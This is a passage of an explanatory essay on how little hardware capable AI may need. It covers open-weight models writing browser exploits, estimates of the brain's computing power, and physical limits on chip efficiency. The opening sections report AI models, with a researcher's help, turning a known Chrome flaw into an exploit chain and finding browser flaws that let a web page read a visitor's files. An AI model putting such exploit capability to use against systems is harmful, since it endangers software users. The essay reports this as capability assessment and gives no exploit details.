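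In one Anthropic session, GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits, even though it has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as the full GLM-5.3. The work took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. This was a single success with an expert's help, so we can't infer a success rate from it. A model of this size is also still far too large to run on a gaming graphics card.

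Finding an unknown flaw takes much more computation. Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. The whole search took about a thousand runs and cost almost $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings. Someone who later shows a small model the right few lines of code and asks what is wrong with them avoids nearly all of that cost.

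False alarms also matter more in a search. A model that called every piece of code faulty would "find" every known flaw but be useless on a million lines of mostly sound code. Automatic tools can confirm that a program really crashes, but someone still has to work out which crashes matter. According to noze, the paper that introduced CyberGym, another hacking test, reports that people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3's most impressive score was 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than those of the leading American models Z.ai compared it with. But CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, so the score is weak evidence of how well GLM-5.3 searches for new ones.

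There is some direct evidence that GLM-5.3 can search for software flaws. An Anthropic researcher had it work for a day on a copy of a popular browser, and spent less than an hour of their own time on the work. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's developers.

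A search also takes more hardware or more time than a single exploit. If each of a thousand runs took eight hours, as the Chrome session did, a machine that handled one run at a time would need eleven months.

### One training run, many servers

GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, which take up about 750 GB at 8 bits each. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, which is the same size, at that precision on data-centre chips. The eight-chip DGX B300 has almost three times the memory GLM-5.3 needs at 8 bits. At 4 bits, GLM-5.3 would take up about 375 GB, which would fit in the memory of the $91,100 desktop but is still twelve times the memory of the best gaming card.

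GLM-5.3-Flash comes closer to running on home hardware. At 4 bits it takes up 160 GB. If someone compressed it as heavily as the version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that runs on a MacBook, it would take up about 90 GB and fit on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. Such coarse rounding might make it too unreliable for an eight-hour task.

Suppose that training a model of this kind takes 10^25 FLOP. An eight-chip server working at 40% of its full speed would need about 40 years to train it, but can run the finished model on the day its owner downloads it. Once the developer has paid for the training, every other user needs only a server, which they can rent. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that users can also copy the model, change it and run it privately, and that nobody can take it back. Defenders can use the model on their own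 software, but they cannot stop an attacker from having a copy.

Rules on training can therefore keep anyone from developing a dangerous ability, but they can't protect people from a model once someone publishes or steals its weights. A company's own restraint offers even less protection. Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview private, which gave defenders several months to prepare but could not stop Z.ai from training and publishing its own model.

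A government that watched only for very large training runs could also miss the step that matters, the further training of an existing base model. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June could build on that model without repeating the base model's training run. They still lacked Z.ai's practice tasks and expertise, and perhaps a large cluster for the further training.

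Once a model is released, the main hardware barrier left is the machine needed to run it, and that requirement is shrinking too. If the densing law continues to hold, a model that fits on an RTX 5090 could match GLM-5.3 by about the end of 2027, or later if writing exploits depends heavily on detailed knowledge of particular software.

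## The human brain as evidence for what little hardware can do

The human brain is evidence of how little hardware AI could need with better algorithms than those in today's chess programs and language models. It weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, roughly a thirtieth of what a top gaming card draws, yet it can learn almost any kind of mental work, from physics to running a company. So a physical system of that size and power can have general intelligence. If the brain also computes no faster than a gaming card, many homes already have hardware fast enough for human-level AI, but nobody has written the algorithm yet.

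### What one brain proves

The brain is proof that human-level intelligence can run on little power. But it's possible that no one will find the algorithm, and neuroscientists still cannot explain how the brain does most of what it does.

Nor does it prove that silicon chips can run the algorithm as cheaply. The brain stores what it learns largely in its synapses, the roughly 100 trillion connections between its nerve cells, and the same synapses also do much of the computing. A graphics card keeps its memory apart from its arithmetic units and has to move data between them. An algorithm that suits one kind of hardware may run badly on the other. (How close the brain comes to the thermodynamic limits on computing is a separate question.)

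Poor energy efficiency alone would not make such a machine too expensive to run. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain for clues about future AI, points out that a machine using a thousand times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts and cost about $2 an hour in electricity. A small business could afford that. But efficiency matters a great deal for the smallest devices, because a phone can draw only about 5 watts, less than the brain uses.

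### Carlsmith's four methods

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that doing the brain's work would take 10^14 instructions per second, which Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, converts to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The futurist Ray Kurzweil put the figure at 10^16 calculations per second. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom got 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail a simulated brain has to include.

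Grace used Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power to calculate that equivalent hardware cost about $3 an hour in 2015. No AI came close to human ability that year, so either Moravec's estimate was far too low or AI mainly lacked the right software.

Five years later, Carlsmith (2020) made a more thorough estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain does. Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, published a summary of the main steps.

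Carlsmith puts the most weight on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's signals. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, connected by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times a second, so spikes arrive at synapses 10^13 to 10^15 times a second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

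Working out when each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range. He doubts the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, would add much to the total.

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. Moravec estimated that the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does about 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times larger, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. But he assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and it does much more. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's output use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, although nobody has shown that the task requires that many.

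Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex, the region that processes input from the eyes. An efficient image classifier uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise around ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. His middle case assumes that fully matching people at the task would take 100 times as much, and that the task uses 0.01–0.1% of the brain. Those two assumptions, whose values he calls "very made-up", put the whole brain at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

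The limit method is to calculate how many operations per second an ideal computer could perform on the brain's 20 watts, given the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing a bit. The result is about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erases one bit, or about 10^19 if each erases as many bits as in today's chips. This isn't a strict upper bound, because the brain may not compute in operations like these, and in theory a computer can do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits.

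The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information around internally. Carlsmith reports two attempts but did not check either of them.

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional, Moravec's retina figure | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional, neural networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional, visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
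| Limit | at most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication, Paul Christiano's comparison with a V100 GPU | 10^14 or less |
| Communication, AI Impacts' comparison with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what a human brain does, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is necessary at under 10%. A single H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so if that is enough, one H100 with enough memory and the right software could do what a brain does.

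The estimate could be too high or too low. Nobody can reliably measure what a neuron computes while an animal behaves normally. One study needed a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron accurately, and modelling every neuron that way would take around 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, also warns that the experts he consulted may lean towards low estimates.

The brain can show only how much computing is enough. Open Philanthropy compares this to planning a bridge by studying an old one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then that many are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need far fewer. Brains also evolved under constraints that chip designers don't have. They had to be made of slow, noisy cells that grow inside a skull, and evolution could never start over with a new design.

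### Byrnes's case for one gaming PC

In January 2023 Byrnes argued that a gaming PC could probably run an AI as good at science as the great twentieth-century mathematician John von Neumann, three years after people widely know how to build one. He chose this level because he thinks such an AI could plan and carry out a catastrophe even if others have stronger AI.

He starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method and takes values near the low end. He thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better guess than 10^15, because the higher figure assumes that all neurons have as many connections as the large ones in the cortex (the brain's outer layer). He also thinks most synapses receive closer to 0.1 spikes a second than 1. That leaves 10^13 to 10^14 arrivals a second. One FLOP each seems enough to him, because a neuron's branches may do little more than combine a few yes-or-no signals. The total is at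 most

10^14 arrivals per second × 1 FLOP = 10^14 FLOP/s.

The RTX 4090, the top gaming card at the time, performs 8.3 × 10^13.

Byrnes regards 10^14 as a very conservative upper bound. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which is thousands of times slower. Modelling the brain spike by spike is like simulating the calculator. Someone who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a graphics card, which Byrnes guesses would save another factor of 100, though he admits he gives no justification for that number.

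The less familiar half of his argument is about memory. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as vocabulary and general facts, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 GB. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount. By the measurements described earlier, a language model with 27 billion parameters can hold 7 to 12 GB of facts, and it fits on a gaming graphics card.

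The card reads 1,000 GB a second, so it could go through 10 GB of memory a hundred times a second. Byrnes thinks this speed is very likely enough for human-speed thought, especially since people seem to use only a small part of their memory at any moment. For example, someone may need a hint before a painting reminds them of a drawing from school, which suggests that the brain does not search all its memories each time.

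Based on all this, he estimated a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run such an AI at human speed, and an 85% chance that a top gaming PC of 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

In June 2024 Byrnes corrected the memory figure. A reader had reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 or more books almost word for word. The text of those books alone might compress to 3 GB, and Peek also memorised things that compress badly, such as phone books. Byrnes now felt more comfortable with a limit of 100 GB.

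He kept his probabilities, saying they had already allowed for errors of that size. But 100 GB no longer fits in the RTX 4090's 24 GB, or in the 32 GB of its successor. Most of it would have to be kept in the PC's main memory, which typically delivers around 100 GB a second, so reading all of it once would take about a second instead of a tenth of a second. The estimate now depends much more on his idea that most of a person's knowledge is inactive at any given time.

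Byrnes also listed how he might turn out to be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, starting with what he thought likeliest:

- Researchers might miss an important principle that makes the brain efficient, make up for it with brute force, and still not find it several years later.
- Something that he or everyone else has failed to think of might matter.
- His memory argument might be confused. If each synapse really counts, an AI might need 10 to 100 TB.
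- Researchers might find an algorithm in which a small part does all the work, and not notice that the rest is unnecessary. He considers this unlikely to last three years.

The list leaves out the possibility that nobody finds such an algorithm, because he assumes from the start that people have found it. The chance that gaming PCs will ever run human-level AI is therefore lower than his 75%. How much lower depends on how likely it is that the research fails or that governments stop it.

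### Cannell's objection: synapses and bandwidth

Jacob Cannell, who has also written at length about brains and computing, accepts 10^14 spike arrivals a second but thinks a graphics card handles them badly. A card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. The brain's wiring is sparse, which means that most neurons have no connection to most others. If a card treats this wiring as a full grid, it has to process at least ten times as many connections, nearly all of them zeros, and it has to do so about 100 times a second:

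10^15 connections × 100 per second = 10^17 FLOP/s.

That is 1,000 times Byrnes's figure. Memory bandwidth is a separate problem. A single brain has one stream of thought, so the card can't read a connection once and use it for many users, as a company does when it serves a language model. The card has to fetch about one byte for every operation, or 10^14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 reads 10^12 bytes a second, so running one brain would take at least 100 of them.

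Storing the connections would take even more hardware. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses take up 100 TB, which would fill the memory of about 4,000 RTX 4090s or nearly 50 of the eight-chip servers. In reply to Byrnes, an engineer who works on AI chips assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each. He calculated that 17 H100s could do the arithmetic, but that holding the 68 TB of connections would take about 960 data-centre chips, costing some $24 million.

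Byrnes replies that counting synapses overstates how much the brain knows. The visual cortex probably learns to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, while a program needs to store that skill only once. Cannell answers that this redundancy saves computation. A computer can often do less work if it stores the same information less compactly, so compressing the brain's contents into 10 GB might greatly increase the computing needed to use them.

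Byrnes and Cannell tested whether storing knowledge densely requires much more computing by comparing the brain with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which stores its knowledge densely. If Cannell is right that it does, GPT-3 should need much more computing per thought than the brain. Byrnes estimated that GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP for something like one thought, and that the language areas of the cortex use ten times as much. Cannell put GPT-3's figure at 8 × 10^11 FLOP and considered it equal to the brain's within the uncertainty. Neither calculation suggests that dense storage requires much extra computing, which favours Byrnes's view, but both depend on a loose guess about what counts as a thought.

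The size of current models also supports his view. The leading open-weight model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about a thirty-sixth of the brain's 10^14 synapses, yet it stores far more facts than any person does, so a machine clearly does not need as many connections as the brain to store a lot of knowledge.

The brain may need its large capacity to learn quickly, though. Cannell estimates that GPT-3 trained on nearly a thousand times as much text as a person takes in, and larger networks usually learn more from each example. Byrnes partly came to agree in 2024. He now thinks a learner needs far more capacity than it takes to store what it ends up knowing, because it has to keep track of a huge number of hypotheses, most of them false. Once it has finished learning, someone can discard the false ones and compress the rest.

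This could mean an AI has to learn on a large machine but can then run on a small one, much as language models do now. But Byrnes thinks real general intelligence has to keep learning while it works. He expects the extra capacity to matter for less than 1% of the brain's activity. If that estimate is too low, the gaming PC could run only a version of the AI that learns poorly.

Cannell has argued that about 1,000 GPUs could run about 1,000 copies of a brain-like AI at once, since the copies can share one set of connections. If he is right, a company could run such AI easily, but a hobbyist who wanted a single copy would still need a large share of those GPUs.

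### Higher and lower guesses

Forecasters have generally expected human-level AI to need much more computing power than Byrnes does. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast from 108 people by early 2023 was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a human-level AI five years after its first demonstration, which would take about 3,600 RTX 4090s. By November 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability* (2019) was 9.9 × 10^16 FLOP/s, from 127 forecasters. That is a third of the earlier figure but still about 1,000 times Byrnes's.

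Byrnes suspects that many forecasters assume AI will reach human level by scaling up today's methods. The Metaculus question also requires less than inventing science as von Neumann did. He thinks a very large language model might meet its criteria by brute force, which would raise the forecast for a reason that has little to do with efficient algorithms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks far less hardware might be enough. In a 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, he said it was plausible that the best algorithms people could ever devise would run AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level general ability) on a 1995 home computer. He did not know whether getting close to that would take a hundred years or a thousand. He added that a superintelligence could probably get AGI to run on a 286, an Intel processor from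 1982.

He gave no calculation. A home computer of 1995 performed around 10^8 operations a second, a millionth of Byrnes's estimate for the brain. The chess experiments showed that a champion-level player can fit on such a machine, but chess needs almost no stored knowledge.

Memory is a more serious obstacle than speed. A 286 can address at most 16 MB. Byrnes's first estimate of what a person knows is about 600 times that, and his corrected estimate is about 6,000 times. Byrnes doubts that 16 MB of knowledge is enough to do what people do, and a 286 is too slow to work out the missing knowledge as it goes. A hard disk could hold more, but reading from it takes time.

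Others have argued about whether a 286 could even catch a ball. One critic calculated that applying a simple filter to every pixel of three small grey images would take the processor 3.3 seconds, by which time the ball would have landed. A computer-vision engineer replied that nobody would write the program that way. It could check one pixel in sixteen to find the ball or the thrower, and then look only at that part of the picture. People do something similar, since they see sharply only in a small patch at the centre of their vision. The exchange shows how easily someone estimating the minimum hardware for a task can instead estimate what one inefficient algorithm needs.

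Yudkowsky does not trust estimates based on the brain in either direction. In his conversation with Ngo, he compares them to predicting an AI's electricity use from a person's energy use. So many different steps lie behind the two numbers that knowing one is almost no help in estimating the other. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* retells Moravec's reasoning as an imagined dialogue, in which an estimate of 10^13 operations a second leads to a forecast of strong AI around 2010. His objection is a good one against using the brain to predict when AI will arrive or how much computing the first version will need. It is much weaker against the claim that a brain's worth of computing is enough, which could be true even if AI works in an entirely different way.

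The differences between these estimates matter a lot for small devices. A laptop, at about 10^13 FLOP/s, reaches only the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. A phone is a few times slower and has room for at most 8 to 12 GB in memory, so it could match the brain only if Byrnes's first memory estimate was right and the algorithm was more efficient than the brain's. The chip in a washing machine is at least 10,000 times too slow even for the low estimate and has less than a megabyte of memory. The brain is therefore no evidence that an embedded chip will ever be enough, though it is decent evidence that a gaming PC might be.

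### Twenty years of learning

Brains also learn with surprisingly little computing. A 20-year-old has been alive for about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds. At Byrnes's upper estimate, the brain's computing over that time comes to

10^14 FLOP/s × 6.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

A hundred RTX 4090s at full speed would do this in about three months, as would one eight-chip server at the more realistic 40% of full speed. The result depends heavily on the assumed speed of the brain, as the table shows for both systems running at 40%.

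| Assumed speed of the brain | FLOP in 20 years | One gaming PC | One eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^21 | 6 years | 9 days |
| 10^14 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^22 | 60 years | 3 months |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^23 | 600 years | 2.5 years |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^25 | 60,000 years | 250 years |

Grok 4's training run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 8,000 times the budget in the second row. If that row is right, today's training methods use far more computing than necessary, and a group too small for anyone to notice could one day train a human-level AI. If the last row is right, the largest training runs already use eight times as much computing as a human upbringing, and the brain gives little reason to expect large savings.

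Brains also differ from current AI in how much computing they use to learn compared with how much they use to work. By age 20, an engineer's brain has done about 20 times as much computing as it then does in a year of work. For AI, Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, estimated that the same ratio might be several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap. One proposal is that a brain of human size would ideally learn for millions of years, but people die long before that. Byrnes suspects this is only a small part of the answer, since people seem to stop improving at many skills well before they die.

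In 2025, Byrnes went further in *Foom & Doom 1*, a post about the sudden arrival of much stronger AI. He guesses that about one gaming card will be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch and to run it. At 10^14 FLOP/s, even a card at full speed would need 24 years for the training, so the guess is practical only if the true requirement is far below his upper bound. With the extra factor of 100 he allows for writing the algorithm directly, a gaming PC would need about seven months.

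A commenter on the same post used a higher figure of 3 × 10^23 FLOP for a human lifetime. That much computing cost roughly $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. At such prices, many more people could afford to test ideas for brain-like learning at full scale.

A single gaming card can't come close to this with today's methods. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* (Thomas, 2025) describes training a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 in just over 48 hours on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. The resulting model is very weak by current standards. Running the same method on the same card for 20 years would not produce a model as capable as von Neumann, so the lifetime computing budget matters little until someone finds a better method.

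### How much of the training evolution did

The obvious objection to the lifetime budget is that it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped a baby's brain, which perhaps should count as training too. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, a forecast of AI progress that drew on Carlsmith's work, included a scenario in which developers have to match the computing done by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. That is far more than any data centre could do. Critics of the scenario argue that even this may be too low, because evolution also needed a world for those animals to live in, and simulating one in detail would take more computing.

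However, everything the brain inherits from evolution has to fit into the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 MB, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. That is less than a tenth of what Byrnes originally thought an adult brain stores. The genome is too small to list the finished connections of 10^14 synapses, so it must mostly contain rules for growing a brain that learns. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out the important rules by trial and error, since people with the same brain design later took up farming and built computers and rockets, which it had not evolved to do.

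A short program can still be very hard to find. Evolution's work resembles AI research more than a single training run, because the search only has to be done once and then everyone who knows the result can use it. The first group to build brain-like AI would also need computing power for the designs that failed. If it had to train a thousand systems before one worked, it would use 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes a large data centre. Anyone who copied the published design would need only 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Small experiments could make the search require considerably less computing power, if they reveal a design's flaws early.

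The need for experience could also slow an AI's learning. To finish 20 years of learning in three months, an AI has to take in experience about 80 times faster than a child does. It can process text and video at that speed, but it can get conversations, laboratory work and physical practice that fast only by using a good simulation or combining the experience of many copies. People also learn from a culture built by billions of others, but an AI can get much of that from the books and websites that language models already train on.

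It is unclear whether anyone will find this algorithm. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that most of Cotra's assumptions held up, but the central forecast, human-level AI in the 2050s, now looks too late. Current forecasts mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The methods behind that faster progress use far more computing than a human brain does in a lifetime, at least by the lower estimates of the brain's speed.

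Some of Byrnes's critics see no sign of a method that needs less computing power. One thinks most gains come from scale, because several alternatives to the Transformer perform about as well as it does, but not much better. Another points out that neuroscience is an old field and still has not found the brain's core algorithm. Byrnes expects that once people understand the algorithm in broad outline, some 100,000 existing papers on the brain's details will help them fill in the rest quickly. If he is right, a long period without progress should not reassure us much, because the computing power required could fall from a data centre to a few servers within a few years of the discovery.

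## Physical limits on computing per watt and per gram

Even with an algorithm as efficient as the brain's, a small device would need a chip fast enough to run it. A phone can draw about 5 watts, and a battery-powered sensor may have only a thousandth of a watt. Physics limits how much computing any chip can do with a given amount of power.

### The least energy that erasing a bit can take

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. His argument uses entropy, a measure of how many states a system could be in. A system with W equally likely states has entropy k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin.

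A memory cell that holds an unknown bit has two possible states. After erasure it has only one, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2. Total entropy never falls, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), notes from conversations with a physicist, describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy. At temperature T, adding k ln 2 of entropy to the surroundings costs

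kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

at 300 K, a warm room. This is the Landauer limit. The brain's 20 watts would pay for 20 / (2.9 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Riedel accepts a bound of about this size but expects the brain to compute far less, because most of what happens in its cells produces heat without computing anything.

Cooling a computer lowers the minimum energy it must use but doesn't save energy overall. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the minimum, but at −269 °C, where the minimum is about 70 times lower than at room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy removing the heat to cancel that gain exactly, and real ones use far more.

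### Why a useful operation costs much more

An operation usually erases several bits. When an AND gate outputs 0, for example, its two inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the output doesn't show which. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about 10 erasures for an operation on 8-bit numbers, since such an operation takes in two numbers and outputs one. That would allow 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.

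Reliability takes more energy than the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. A transistor keeps its bit behind an energy barrier, and random heat motion crosses a barrier of energy E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), so a barrier of kT ln 2 would fail half the time. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, that makes 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second. Keeping errors below one a second then takes a barrier of about 44 kT, or 64 times the Landauer limit, and an ordinary chip turns all of that energy into heat.

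Moving data uses the most energy. A chip sends a bit by charging a wire, which takes energy in proportion to the wire's length and the square of the voltage. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical energy figures for CMOS chips, the standard kind of silicon chip. One femtojoule (fJ) is 10^-15 joules.

| Step | Energy |
|---|---|
| Landauer limit, for comparison | 0.000003 fJ |
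| Switching one logic gate | 0.1–100 fJ |
| One 16-bit operation | about 150 fJ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 fJ |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000–10,000 fJ |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5,000 fJ |

Fetching a 16-bit number from main memory therefore takes 80,000 fJ, over 500 times as much as the operation that uses it.

### How much better ordinary chips can get

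Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated the best efficiency that ordinary silicon could ever reach. They added up the energy for switching transistors and for charging wires:

energy per operation = switches × energy per switch + wires × energy per wire.

They assumed that a 4-bit operation needs 30 to 3,000 switches and as many wires. Each switch would use 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, and each wire would be 12.5 to 190 nanometres long and carry 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Drawing values at random from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that uses this estimate, gives a range of 1.6 × 10^14 to 10^17 for two standard deviations either side.

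The circuitry needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits. The ceiling for 16-bit operations is therefore 16 times lower than for 4-bit operations, at about 2.9 × 10^14 per joule. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, they would reach the ceiling in about two decades.

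The newer DGX B300 server performs about 1.2 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, 1/240 of the 16-bit ceiling. This is no better than the H100, although the server's figure includes the power for its fans and other parts. With 4-bit numbers it performs 7 × 10^12 operations per joule, 1/650 of the 4-bit ceiling. So much of the recent gain has come from shorter numbers, which can't continue for long.

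Improvements in manufacturing are slower. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's experimental chip of June 2026 is up to 70% more energy-efficient than its 2021 predecessor. If efficiency had doubled every 2.7 years, it would have increased by a factor of 3.6 in that time.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a much higher minimum of about 100 fJ per operation, which would leave chips almost no room to become more efficient. It cites Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu for this figure, but their central estimate is 3.4 fJ for a 16-bit operation and 0.2 fJ for a 4-bit one.

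### What this means for a phone and a sensor

The table shows what each device could do on its power supply. The third column uses the central estimate for the silicon ceiling. The last column shows how much data the device could read from memory if it used all its power for this, at today's 5,000 fJ per bit.

| Device | Power | 16-bit FLOP/s at the ceiling | Memory reads at today's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
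| Gaming card | 575 watts | 2 × 10^17 | 14,000 GB/s |
| Laptop | 45 watts | 10^16 | 1,100 GB/s |
| Phone | 5 watts | 1.5 × 10^15 | 125 GB/s |
| Sensor | 1 milliwatt | 3 × 10^11 | 0.025 GB/s |

A phone at the ceiling would be faster than an H100 and would reach the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain. If the true ceiling is two standard deviations lower, the phone would reach only 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, half of Byrnes's upper bound for the brain.

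Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic. Byrnes thinks 1,000 GB a second is very likely enough for a brain-like AI. At today's cost, reading that much takes

8 × 10^12 bits per second × 5 × 10^-12 joules = 40 watts,

eight times what a phone can draw. If the memory were so close that reading a bit cost no more than sending it across a chip, the total would be about 5 watts. So a phone would need either memory much closer to its processor or an algorithm that reads less.

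At the ceiling, a one-milliwatt sensor could do the arithmetic for one superhuman Go move in about seven seconds. But with even a small 2 GB language model, it would take 80 seconds per token just to read the parameters, so a reasoning model's 20,000-token answer would take over two weeks.

### Is the brain already near the limit?

If nothing could compute much more efficiently than the brain, a 5-watt phone could match it only by using a more economical algorithm. Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limits for a machine of its size. The argument runs as follows:

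1. A reliable bit takes far more than kT ln 2, up to about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules).
2. Wires and nerve fibres lose about that much energy for every nanometre a bit travels. For all the brain's wiring, this comes to 0.1 to 1 watt.
3. A synapse multiplies signals in analog form, by adding up many charged particles. Matching 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 of them, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt across the brain.
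4. Cannell puts the brain's total at about 10 watts, so there is little waste.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that thermodynamics requires none of these energy losses. A machine needs a high energy barrier to hold a bit reliably, but in principle it can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. A machine also doesn't have to multiply in analog. Cannell's figure for an 8-bit multiplication is about 6,000 electronvolts, while the thermodynamic minimum for a digital one is under 0.32 electronvolts.

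In the comments, Cannell replied that the claim applied only to ordinary, irreversible computers, and agreed to say "limits for conventional computation" in future.

Byrnes disputes the second step even for ordinary wires. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, he points out that a transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal in a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost in a wire depends on the square of the voltage, so wires lose up to a million times more than they have to. Engineers could fix this with tiny voltage converters or a new kind of switch. Some of these exist in laboratories, but Byrnes doubts they will reach commercial chips soon.

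The brain may also not be a good example of its own kind of machine. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* noted that a synapse releases around 10,000 molecules to pass on one spike and then has to pump them back. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores a connection strength and adjusts it as the brain learns, which takes more precision than passing on a single bit. The commenter did not think this explained so much redundancy.

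Cannell's conclusion about chips holds up well. The estimate that graphics chips have one or two orders of magnitude left to improve agrees with the 207-fold figure. Even the disputed estimate of about 1 fJ per multiplication is close to the limit for 8-bit numbers on silicon. But the second and third steps of the argument describe how brains and today's chips work, and other machines could work differently.

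The conclusion about the brain is weaker. The brain uses 20 watts for 10^14 spike arrivals a second, or 200 fJ each. If one operation per arrival is enough, silicon at its efficiency ceiling could do the same arithmetic for about a two-hundredth of the energy. Even if the brain were perfectly efficient, another algorithm might need fewer operations.

### Computing without erasing

A computer can avoid the Landauer limit if it never erases anything. If it replaces 3 and 5 with their sum, 8, the original numbers are lost. If it keeps the 3 next to the 8, it can subtract to get the 5 back, so the step is reversible. But leftovers like the 3 soon fill the memory.

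In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM found a way to clear the intermediate results a calculation leaves in memory. The computer finishes its calculation, copies the answer, and then runs the whole calculation backwards until the memory is blank again. Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* compares this to a hiker retracing the trail and removing every footprint. According to Riedel, the method makes a large computation only two or three times slower.

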